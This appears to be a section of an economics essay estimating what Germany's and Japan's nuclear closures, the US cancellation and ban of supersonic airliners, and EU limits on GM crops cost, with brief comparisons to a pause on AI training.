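### Germany's early closures

Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors soon after Fukushima and set dates for closing the rest. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the closures cost society between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

The economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants, because a comparison of Germany before and after 2011 would also have picked up the effects of new wind and solar power and of changes in fuel prices and demand. The model predicts each plant's output from the demand for electricity, the prices of coal and gas, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the transmission lines (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). The economists used data from 2010 to 2019 to compare a case with the closures to one in which the reactors kept running.

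Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables. Wholesale electricity prices rose, but most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, mainly from burning more coal. A 2019 draft of the study put the total higher, at about $12 billion a year, with over 70 percent of it due to roughly 1,100 extra deaths annually.

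*The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, estimates that the phase-out caused 19,200 premature deaths and 730 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. That is about 1,400 deaths a year over the fourteen years from 2011, close to the estimate in the economists' draft. The group's figure of €57 billion for the carbon dioxide is less reliable because it applies the September 2025 price of a European emissions permit, €78 a tonne, to every tonne since 2011. Permits cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s.

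A cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year is about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of Germany's 2015 GDP. Replacing CFCs cost the United States about 0.03 percent of GDP a year, by the National Academies' estimate. Over nine years, the German closures cost a total of 0.9 to 2.4 percent of one year's GDP, similar to or higher than the share the United States spent on Y2K repairs. Little of the German cost would appear in growth statistics, because most of it is the value that economists place on avoiding deaths.

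In return, Germans got a lower risk of a nuclear accident. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly €180 billion. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents in the worst category. At that rate, eight reactors have about a 0.1 percent chance of such an accident each year, and removing that chance is worth about €200 million a year. The risk or the damage would have to be fifteen times greater for the benefit to match even the lowest estimate of the closures' cost. This simple calculation leaves out nuclear waste and the fear of living near a reactor, but it is consistent with what Jarvis and colleagues concluded, that the closures look worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimates the danger.

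### Cold homes in Japan

Japan stopped all its reactors after Fukushima and kept most of them idle while regulators wrote and applied stricter safety rules. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* that households used less electricity when the price went up, and more people died during very cold weather, when heating protects the old and the sick. In a 2019 draft, they estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28 percent of the population. That was more than the deaths they attributed to the accident itself, nearly all of which came from the evacuation rather than radiation.

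These deaths are separate from those caused by air pollution, so an estimate of the harm from closing reactors that counts only pollution leaves them out. The number of deaths also depends on who pays for the replacement power. If the government had covered the higher fuel bills from taxes, Japan would have lost just as much money, but fewer people would have turned off their heating.

### If reactors had kept getting cheaper

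The largest estimates are of the harm that unbuilt reactors could have prevented. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculates that building reactors faster could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths and 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2015.

The calculation starts with the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. Early American reactors had a learning rate of 23 percent. They cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, by the time the world had started building 32 gigawatts of reactors. At the same rate, the next doubling would have brought the cost down to about $770. By 2015 capacity had doubled almost four times, so at that rate an American reactor would have cost about $350 per kilowatt, instead of the actual $3,881.

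These are overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the reactor were built in one night. Lang then considers what would have happened if the world had also built more. In the linear scenario, the world keeps adding 30 gigawatts a year, as it did in the mid-1980s. In the accelerating scenario, construction keeps speeding up as it did from 1960 to 1976.

| | Capacity in 2015 | US overnight cost per kilowatt | Deaths avoided | Carbon dioxide avoided |
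|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 383 GW | $3,881 | – | – |
| Linear | 1,096 GW | $246 | 4.2 million | 69 billion tonnes |
| Accelerating | 2,366 GW | $177 | 9.5 million | 174 billion tonnes |

The assumption that costs would have kept falling is doubtful. Lang's cost data come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the earliest reactors reveal little about later ones. Most were demonstration plants of tens of megawatts, or a couple of hundred at most. Larger plants usually cost less per kilowatt, so some of the early fall in cost came from building bigger reactors. Engineers could increase reactor size tenfold, from 100 megawatts to 1,000, but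 they couldn't do so again every decade.

The next group, ordered between 1964 and 1967, were turnkey plants, which manufacturers promised to deliver complete at a fixed price. The manufacturers lost heavily on these contracts, so a utility could pay well below what its plant cost to build.

The extrapolation also produces strangely low costs. In the accelerating scenario, a French reactor costs $89 per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt plant would cost $89 million instead of the actual $4.8 billion. Lang replies that there is no physical reason why costs couldn't have kept falling, and points to South Korea, where the learning rate since 1972 has been 33 percent. That figure measures Korean costs against world capacity, which has doubled only a few times since then. Measured against South Korea's own capacity, the rate is 12 percent. Koomey and colleagues add that the figures come from the country's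 nuclear utility and that nobody has independently audited them.

But much of Lang's argument holds without this assumption. If American costs had stayed at $1,000 per kilowatt, reactors in 2015 would have cost about a quarter of what they did. The actual rise in costs accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap between the 2015 cost and Lang's $350, and the further fall that might have happened accounts for the rest.

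The number of deaths is probably too high as well. Lang assumes that coal power kills 60 people per terawatt-hour, but also cites an estimate by Kharecha and Hansen that nuclear power had prevented 1.84 million deaths by 2009, or about 29 per terawatt-hour. At that rate, nuclear power would have saved 2 million lives in the linear scenario and 4.7 million in the accelerating one.

Even 29 deaths per terawatt-hour looks high for a rich country whose coal plants filter their smoke. American reactors generated about 780 terawatt-hours in 2005, so replacing them with coal would have killed nearly 23,000 people that year at that rate and 47,000 at Lang's. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a National Research Council study that put the number in the thousands. Coal plants in China and India are often dirtier and have more people living nearby, so the higher rates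 may be more accurate there.

Other estimates also extend old trends. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* estimates that continued ambitious building would have avoided 28.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions since 1991, less than half the figure in Lang's linear scenario. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* describes work by economists who extrapolated the growth in nuclear plants before Chernobyl. They conclude that the world has 389 fewer plants because of the accident and that people in democracies have lost 318 million years of life.

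To compare Lang's figures with the past remedies, we can value each avoided death at $1 million, far below the American figure because most of the deaths would be in poorer countries. The accelerating scenario avoids 540,000 deaths in 2015, worth 0.7 percent of that year's world GDP. The linear scenario at the lower death rate avoids about 130,000, worth a little under 0.2 percent. Even the smaller loss is about six times what a full CFC phase-out was expected to cost the world each year, and it leaves out any benefit from cheaper electricity.

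### Why American reactors became expensive

Lang doesn't investigate why costs stopped falling, but suggests that public fear of nuclear power and the regulations that followed were a likely root cause. If so, restraint caused most of the loss. If reactors became expensive for other reasons, much of the loss would have happened anyway.

According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, builders in the 1960s finished American plants in roughly three to five years. Reactors of similar types routinely needed 12 to 17 years by the late 1970s. Overnight costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000.

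The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* attributes the rise in costs to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, and new safety requirements forced builders to change half-finished plants. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before it. Lang's data also show costs starting to rise in the late 1960s, a decade too early for the accident to have started the trend.

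The rival explanation for the slump is that utilities no longer needed so many plants and couldn't afford them. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year until 1973, enough to double demand in ten years. Growth then slowed to between 2 and 3 percent. At 2.5 percent, demand rises by 28 percent in ten years, so a utility that had ordered enough plants for a doubling had ordered more than three times the new capacity it needed.

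High interest rates made the problem worse. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a reactor, in equal amounts each year. If construction takes five years and the interest rate is 5 percent, the total cost with interest is $1.13 billion when the reactor opens. Either stretching construction to twelve years or raising the rate to 12 percent increases it to about $1.35 billion. Both changes together increase it to $2.13 billion. Slow regulators and high interest rates therefore amplified each other's effects, so there is no correct way to divide the extra cost between them.

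Problems on the building sites also raised costs. Weak demand and high interest rates can't explain most of the rise in overnight costs, which exclude interest and would be high even if every plant were needed.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled. It also examined four standard reactor designs separately. None had become cheaper with practice, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

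One study broke down the increase in the cost of a common reactor design between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The Department of Energy's cost database attributed the rise in these costs to the spread of safety rules, but also to constant redesign, rework and low morale. New rules were more disruptive than they would have been on well-run projects, because builders often started before engineers had finished the plans and could be forced to tear out something they had just installed.

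The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explain only part of the increase. Workers at recent plants have been up to thirteen times less productive than the industry expected.

Regulation was therefore a major cause of the higher building costs, and poor management made its effects worse. Weak demand and expensive loans do more to explain why utilities cancelled so many orders. French costs rose more modestly, which suggests that American costs didn't have to rise as much as they did. Koomey and colleagues argue that the official French figures understate the increase. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) reply that their critics confuse changes in what reactors cost with the gap between estimates and final bills. The distinction matters because a plant can go far over budget and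 still cost less than the one before it. Both sides nonetheless accept that American costs rose sharply.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants. If lighter rules could have saved half of the $125 billion that American utilities had invested in them by 1985, the resource cost would have been about 1.4 percent of that year's GDP, slightly more than the Y2K repairs. Some of that money bought safer plants, so the net loss would be smaller.

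### Closed reactors that opened again

Power from existing reactors became more valuable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared in Europe. Deschenes noted in 2022 that South Korea had paused its phase-out over concerns about energy security. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law, and that October Italy's government approved a bill to allow nuclear power again. Japan had restarted 14 reactors by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 the company that owns the Fukushima plant restarted one of its other reactors for the first time since the accident.

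In the United States, much of the new demand comes from data centres. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power for twenty years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for a closed reactor in Iowa. Regulators hadn't forced either plant to shut, so the restarts are evidence that nuclear power has become more valuable, not that a government has lifted a restraint.

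Some governments have kept their restrictions on nuclear power even as giving it up became more expensive. During its worst energy crisis in decades, in 2022, Germany extended the life of its last three reactors by only three and a half months, to April 2023. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

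How easily a country can return to nuclear power depends partly on whether it kept its reactors. The owner of the Three Mile Island reactor expected to spend $1.6 billion to reopen it, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. Eash-Gates and colleagues put the cost of the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia at $11,000 per kilowatt, and the final cost was higher. Japan stopped its last running reactor in 2013 but left its reactors standing, and it restarted the first of them in 2015. Italy has no plants to reopen, and almost forty years after its first referendum it still generates no nuclear power.

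A pause on training stronger AI models would resemble Japan's shutdown more than Italy's ban. Companies would keep their existing models, their staff and most of their chips, so they could resume training within months of a government lifting the pause. A pause would therefore be cheaper to correct if it proved to be a mistake, but also easier for the industry to overturn.

Pressure to overturn a pause on AI could also build much faster. Coal and gas kept German homes supplied, and the nuclear closures cost 0.1 to 0.3 percent of GDP a year. In the earlier example, in which AI raises annual growth from 2 percent to 5 percent, a pause that stopped all of the extra growth would leave output 0.3 percent lower within about six weeks than it would otherwise have been.

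## What did giving up supersonic airliners cost?

The United States gave up supersonic airliners in two decisions. In March 1971 Congress stopped subsidizing Boeing's supersonic airliner, which the company could still have built with its own money. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country. The cost of the ban is much harder to estimate than the cost of ending the subsidy, because the ban closed a market to every supersonic design, including ones no engineer had yet thought of.

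### What Congress cancelled

In 1963 Pan Am, the leading American international airline, joined the British and French national airlines in ordering Concorde, which was still being designed. The next day, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*, President Kennedy called for a "commercially successful" American rival. But the Stanford Research Institute, which had supplied his market estimates, had concluded that there was "no economic justification" for the programme.

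*Advice and Dissent*, a book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, adds that even the companies bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the aircraft would compete with large ordinary jets. Officials went ahead partly because they feared that Europe or the Soviet Union would dominate the market. Taxpayers eventually paid about 90 percent of the cost of developing the prototypes.

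*The SST and the Good Earth* (Magruder, 1970), by the programme's director, made the supporters' case. Boeing's design would carry 260 to 298 passengers from 1978 and give airlines a 21 to 27 percent economic advantage over Concorde. It would hold about two-thirds as many people as a Boeing 747 but do nearly twice as much work, because it could make more trips. The comparison with the 747 is weak evidence of profit, since an aircraft can carry more people each day and still lose money on every seat.

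The government forecast sales of about 500 aircraft by 1990. At roughly $40 million each, those sales would have totaled $20 billion. Spread over 1978 to 1990, that is about 0.14 percent of 1971 GDP per year. The gain to society would have been much smaller than the sales, as is true of any sales figure.

Magruder also warned that Europe could take over the wider airliner market. Airlines outside the communist countries bought about 84 percent of their jets from the United States, but they preferred to buy a whole family of aircraft from one supplier. European companies would soon offer Concorde for long routes, a 250-seat airbus for busy ones, and the Mercure for short ones. He was partly right. Airbus became Boeing's equal, but with ordinary jets, and Concorde and the Mercure both sold badly.

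Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and the possible damage to the atmosphere. Some said the aircraft would be as loud as 50 ordinary jets taking off together. Magruder called this "scientific mischief," because people find 50 equal sources of noise only about three and a half times as annoying as one. He said the noise would be confined to the airport, and that people in nearby neighbourhoods would find the new aircraft half as annoying as existing long-range jets.

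Magruder argued that 400 aircraft making four flights a day would add only as much water vapour to the stratosphere as one severe thunderstorm. His comparison left out nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. In August 1971, after Congress had voted, the chemist Harold Johnston identified these as a greater threat to ozone. Estimates of the damage later rose and fell as chemists learned more about the reactions.

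In March 1971 the House narrowly voted to remove the programme's remaining $134 million for that year, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971). The Senate agreed by 51 votes to 46, despite pressure from the Nixon administration, unions and industry, according to a student newspaper's *Senate Defeats SST*. By then the government had invested $864 million over seven years, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance*.

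The administration tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate voted against it 58 to 37. It then voted 92 to 3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines, as the Press reported in *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). These payments brought the total to around $1 billion, or a little under 0.1 percent of GDP.

Boeing immediately laid off 7,500 workers, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history. The company cut tens of thousands of other jobs around that time, mainly because airlines had stopped ordering ordinary jets. The layoffs caused hardship in Seattle, but taxpayers would have paid most of the 7,500 workers' wages and could now spend that money on something else.

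### What happened to Concorde

Concorde entered service in 1976 and halved the flight time between New York and London. It is the best evidence of how the American aircraft might have fared, although the two designs differed in size and speed.

| | American airliner, as planned | Concorde, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 260–298 | About 100 |
| Cruising speed | 1,800 mph | 1,350 mph |
| Start of service | 1978 | 1976 |
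| Aircraft in airline service | About 500 by 1990 (forecast) | 14 |
| Public money | About $1 billion before cancellation | £1.5–2.1 billion |

The British and French governments spent about half a percent of their countries' combined 1976 GDP on Concorde. Many airlines had reserved one, but only the two national airlines took any, some of them for a nominal price. Pan Am and TWA dropped out in January 1973, two months before the FAA banned supersonic flight over land. The timing doesn't prove that the ban was irrelevant, because both airlines already expected such restrictions.

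Fuel was a severe handicap. Concorde burned about 0.8 tonnes of fuel per seat between London and New York, around four times as much as a 747. In 1972, when American airlines paid about 12 cents a gallon, the difference cost roughly $24 a seat. By 1981 fuel cost about a dollar a gallon and the difference had risen to around $200 a seat, while prices in general had only slightly more than doubled.

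British Airways still made money on Concorde, mostly by charging very high fares. It reportedly took in £1.75 billion over the aircraft's life against operating costs of about £1 billion. That £750 million surplus could not have repaid the governments, especially after inflation. Passengers gained too, since many would have paid more than the fare to save three or four hours. But there were few of them, and people living near the airports put up with the noise.

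The Soviet rival, the Tu-144, did worse. It made only 55 scheduled passenger flights before the airline withdrew it in 1978.

### A lost gain or an avoided loss?

Congress probably saved the country money by stopping the American program at $1 billion. If the aircraft had cost taxpayers as much as Concorde cost the British and French, they would have paid $2.7 billion to $3.8 billion at 1976 exchange rates. The further loss would have been about 0.1 to 0.15 percent of GDP. The American aircraft was larger and faster than Concorde, so its development could easily have cost more.

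Supporters of the American design could fairly argue that Concorde was too small to be a good guide, since an aircraft with nearly three times as many seats could spread the cost of its crew and development over more passengers. But the advantage Magruder claimed was too small to solve the fuel problem. If the American design had used 27 percent less fuel per seat than Concorde, it would still have used almost three times as much per seat as a 747.

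Congress was also lucky, because few of the senators who voted in 1971 expected oil prices to quadruple within three years. If fuel had stayed cheap, the aircraft might have found a modest market on ocean routes, though the Stanford researchers had rejected the economic case before prices rose.

Cancelling the prototypes did give up some information. Magruder had promised $27.6 million of research on noise and the environment before any decision to put the aircraft into production. Congress could have paid for the research and the two prototypes before deciding on production. Americans learned much of what they needed from Concorde, at British and French expense. A country that restrains AI might also learn from others that carry on, but it would still be harmed if their AI caused a global catastrophe.

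This case is weak evidence that people willingly give up valuable technologies, because the airliner had few private investors and, judging by Concorde's later record, few customers would have paid a price that covered its cost. AI companies already have many paying customers and raise most of their money privately, though they may not prove profitable either.

### The designs nobody tried

The 1973 ban is more likely to have caused a large loss. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on the way down and reach the ground as a loud boom. In 1964, the government flew military jets over Oklahoma City, producing about eight booms a day for six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with the booms.

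Researchers could not agree on an acceptable level of boom, so the FAA banned supersonic speed instead. Its proposal to replace the ban, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), says the agency never objected to supersonic speed itself and thought that aircraft might one day fly that fast without a boom reaching the ground. But the ban applied to supersonic airliners no matter how quiet they were. Regulators could make the same mistake with AI by limiting the computing power used to train a model, which would block safe models as well as dangerous ones.

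A developer could apply for a permit to test an aircraft over a small area, but not to carry paying passengers. The FAA has issued only four permits, the first in 2003. An application costs about $111,000, which is too little to deter an aircraft maker, so companies may have applied so rarely because they lacked a market. Suppose a quiet airliner costs $9 billion to develop. If the maker can sell 300, each sale has to recover $30 million of that cost. If the ban cuts sales to 100, each has to recover $90 million, and investors may not fund the design.

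President Trump took this view in his June 2025 executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, which says "outdated and overly restrictive regulations" have been "stifling American ingenuity" for more than 50 years. The order does not estimate the loss.

The main evidence against Trump's view is that the ban never applied over the oceans. Magruder's 1970 traffic forecast already assumed that supersonic airliners would stay off overland routes. Concorde flew across the Atlantic for 27 years, and no company built a successor. In the 1990s, NASA worked with industry on technology for a 300-seat aircraft that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound, but ended the programme in 1999 without an airliner. Fuel, development costs and noise around airports were obstacles on every route.

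The ban may still have contributed to these failures, because a company that could also have sold to domestic airlines might have found the ocean routes worth serving. The effect was probably small at first, since engineers in 1973 lacked the computers to design a quiet aircraft or to predict from the weather where a boom would go. By the 2000s they had better tools, and the ban may have held back work that was ready to start.

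There are no sales figures for an aircraft that was never built, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a new airliner, says that flying supersonic without an audible boom could take up to 90 minutes off a coast-to-coast flight. Suppose 20 million passengers a year would each have valued the time saved at $150 more than the extra cost of flying faster. The gain would be $3 billion a year, or about 0.01 percent of US GDP. At a 3 percent discount rate, the present value of losing that gain for twenty years would be about 0.14 percent of one year's GDP, somewhat more than the government spent on the cancelled programme.

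There would have to be 220 million such passengers a year for the country to lose even 0.1 percent of GDP, the lowest estimate for Germany's nuclear closures. That is about a quarter of all passengers on domestic flights, most of whom don't fly far enough to save 90 minutes. This estimate can't include inventions useful outside aviation that the ban might have prevented. But the direct loss can't exceed what travellers would pay for shorter flights. The loss from a cap on AI has no such limit, because AI could raise output in most industries.

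### Lifting the ban

The 2025 order required the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency missed that deadline and published its proposal in July 2026. The proposal would let civil aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the pressure of any boom at the surface was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was nearly twenty times that limit.

Pilots can meet this limit through an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and the air near the ground is usually warmer than the air at cruising height, so a shock wave heading downwards bends back up. If the aircraft is flying only slightly faster than sound, the wave turns before it reaches the ground, and people below hear at most a low rumble. Boom demonstrated this with a small test aircraft in February 2025. The method works only at modest supersonic speeds and in suitable weather, so an airliner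 would save less time over land than over the sea.

The FAA estimates that lifting the ban would save $2.4 million in paperwork over five years, because operators would no longer need a new permit each year. It puts no dollar value on the benefits that supporters of supersonic flight care about, because there is no market from which to calculate them.

The FAA has not yet issued a final rule, but Congress may set a deadline. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). Companies also need rules for noise at take-off and landing, which the FAA plans to write separately.

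The proposal wouldn't yet help aircraft like NASA's X-59, because the FAA wants more research before it allows booms above its proposed limit, however soft they sound. The X-59's long, thin shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. It first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). A week later it reached 1.4 times the speed of sound at 55,000 feet, the conditions NASA had planned for its tests, as Aviation Week reported in *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). NASA plans to fly it over towns and ask residents what they think of the noise.

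Boom's airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers. The company had aimed for 2029, but Scott Kirby, chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026, "It's not going to happen in '29" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026). In November, Boom fired the core of its prototype engine for the first time (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026).

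Boom intends to use the core of its aircraft engine in a gas turbine to power AI data centres, and to sell the turbine first. Turbine sales could pay for the aircraft engine, or they could be so profitable that Boom delays its airliner, Overture. So if Overture arrives late or never, it will be hard to tell whether the ban had been holding back a good product.

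## What did Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops cost?

Few airlines wanted supersonic airliners, but farmers outside Europe adopted genetically modified (GM) crops widely, harvesting about 205 million hectares of them in 2024 (Brookes 2026, *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024*). The European Union (EU) allowed its own farmers to grow very few GM crops, so economists can use the gains of farmers elsewhere to estimate what Europe gave up.

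Scientists make a GM crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, into a plant. Nearly all the GM crops on sale are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant, or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops produce a toxin, originally from a bacterium, that kills the larvae of certain insects.

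### From a halt to national bans

The EU approved several GM crops in the 1990s and stopped in 1998. In June 1999 a group of governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on tracing and labelling. The next approval came in May 2004.

By then the stricter rules were in place. A 2001 directive requires a company to submit a risk assessment before anyone can plant its crop. Two regulations from 2003 cover food and animal feed and require a label on any product in which more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient is GM. Meat, milk and eggs need no label, even if the animals ate GM feed.

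The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, and that six countries had banned particular GM products without a proper risk assessment. The panel didn't decide whether GM food was safe. Approvals had already resumed by then, mostly for imports, so the ruling changed little on European farms.

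Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons such as farm policy or land-use planning, without showing that a crop is dangerous. Seventeen of the 28 banned it across their whole territory. The EU has authorised only eleven GM plants for cultivation, according to *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, and seven of them are carnations. Farmers still grow just one, an insect-resistant maize, in Spain and Portugal.

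Europe kept importing GM crops that it wouldn't grow. It buys more than 30 million tons of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mainly from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, according to Farming Portal's *GMOs could shrink Europe's climate footprint, study suggests*. GM varieties cover almost three-quarters of the world's soybean land, so European pigs and chickens eat a lot of GM soy. Masip, Sabalza and colleagues, in *Paradoxical EU agricultural policies on genetically engineered crops*, call the EU's legislation "fragmented, contradictory, and unworkable."

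Europe's restrictions on growing genetically modified crops cost much less than they would have if Europe had also banned imports, because livestock farmers could still buy cheap feed. A country that banned the training of AI models but let its companies use foreign ones would also keep much of the benefit of AI.

### What European farmers lost

*The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops* (Park, McFarlane and colleagues, 2011) estimated that EU farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year. The estimate covered GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet that had already been profitable for farmers elsewhere, and was based on how much EU land could profitably grow each one. Most of the gain would have come from spending less on inputs such as pesticides.

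EU farm output was worth €348.4 billion in 2010, according to the Eurostat figures in Trading Economics' *Output of the agricultural industry*, so the loss was between 0.13 and 0.27 percent of farm output. That was 0.003 to 0.007 percent of the EU's GDP of about €12.8 trillion. Even the higher figure is about a quarter of what replacing CFCs cost the United States each year, by the National Academies' estimate. Twenty years of losses at that rate, discounted at 3 percent, come to about 0.1 percent of one year's GDP, close to what the American government spent on its cancelled supersonic airliner.

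The cost is such a small share of GDP partly because farming is a small part of the European economy. Farming contributed 1.2 percent of the EU's GDP in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Performance of the agricultural sector* (2025). A rule that eliminated a tenth of that contribution would cost 0.12 percent of GDP.

Park and colleagues expected the loss to grow as seed companies brought out new varieties. If the loss had grown only as fast as farm output, it would now be €0.7 billion to €1.5 billion a year. Farm output reached €562.5 billion in 2025, according to Istat's *Economic accounts for agriculture* (2026).

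The range looks plausible compared with results elsewhere. Brookes puts the average gain from GM crops since 1996 at $106 a hectare. At that rate, European farmers would have had to plant GM crops on roughly 6 to 12 million of about 102 million hectares of arable land to earn what Park and colleagues estimated.

Small farms might have gained less. Under many national rules, a farmer who grows GM maize must leave a buffer between it and a neighbour's ordinary maize. On a five-hectare field, the buffer can reduce the profit by a further €60 a hectare, so the GM crop is then worth planting only where pests are severe.

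Romanian farmers had to give up a GM crop they were already using when their country joined the EU in January 2007. They had planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans from 1999 to 2006, and Brookes estimates that they gained about $45 a hectare, mostly because better weed control raised yields. Romania's total soybean area more than halved within two years of joining, although EU subsidies had also made other crops more attractive.

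### Would European harvests have grown?

Supporters of GM crops often quote much larger gains than these. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies that compared GM soybeans, maize or cotton with ordinary varieties on farms or in field trials. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, and reduced pesticide use by 37 percent. The profit figure accounts for the higher price of GM seed. Industry-funded studies didn't report significantly higher yields than the rest.

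The averages are a poor guide to Europe. Yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains about 60 points higher, because poorer farmers lose more of their crop to insects. For herbicide-tolerant crops, profit rose 64 percent on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss.

In *National and global impacts of genetically modified crops*, Hansen and Wingender (2022) studied whole countries instead of farms. This avoids the problem that farmers who adopt a new seed may be better at farming than those who don't. They measured how yields of cotton, maize, soybeans and rapeseed changed after a country approved GM varieties. They compared these changes with those in countries that had not approved them, and with those in crops such as wheat that have no widely grown GM variety. Bad weather or a new subsidy that affected all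 of a country's crops equally would therefore not distort the result.

They found large gains in warm, poor countries but no significant gain for maize, soybeans or rapeseed in countries with a climate and income like those of the United States. American farmers plant GM varieties anyway because doing so lets them spend less on controlling weeds and pests. Park and colleagues likewise found that Europe's gain would have come mainly from cheaper inputs.

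The same doubt applies to the best-known estimate of the environmental cost. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim calculated in 2022 that growing GM crops in the EU would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, or 7.5 percent of EU agricultural emissions. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops* explains the method. The researchers assumed that Europe would plant GM varieties of five crops in the same proportions as the United States, and that yields would rise by 9.7 percent with insect resistance and 6.5 percent with herbicide tolerance, the averages for industrialised countries in an earlier meta-analysis. Each extra tonne of European maize would replace a tonne grown elsewhere, so farmers abroad would clear less forest and grassland.

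At €78 a tonne, the permit price in September 2025, the 33 million tonnes would be worth €2.6 billion a year, well above the estimated loss to farmers. But most of that saving depends on higher yields, and if Hansen and Wingender are right about cool, rich countries, European harvests would hardly have grown. The assumption of one-for-one replacement also probably overstates the benefit, as the institute acknowledges, because the extra maize would lower prices and lead people to use more. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out countries that might have followed Europe's example and planted GM crops.

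| Estimate | What it covers | Loss each year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | EU farm income, around 2010 | €443–929 million | 0.003–0.007% (EU) |
| Kovak and colleagues | Avoidable emissions, priced at €78 a tonne | €2.6 billion | 0.014% (EU) |
| Hansen and Wingender | Crop output lost to bans worldwide, 2019 | $69 billion | 0.08% (world) |

### Research that moved abroad

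None of these estimates includes crops that companies might have developed for Europe if they had expected to sell them there. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops intended only for the European market. In 2013 Monsanto, then the largest seller of GM seed, said it would withdraw its pending applications to grow new crops in the EU. Applications for European field trials fell from more than 200 in 1997 to about a dozen a year two decades later.

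Much of what Germany lost when BASF moved went to North Carolina. The scientists kept working, and the world could still use their results. The greater loss was the research that nobody continued, some of it on problems that matter more in Europe than in America. BASF had been developing a potato that resisted late blight, the disease behind the Irish famine. European growers lose roughly €1 billion a year to blight in ruined crops and spraying. If a resistant potato had prevented half of that, it would have been worth as much as Park and colleagues' lower estimate for all five existing crops combined. But blight often evolves to overcome a plant's resistance, so commercial success was far from certain.

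### The cost in Africa and Asia

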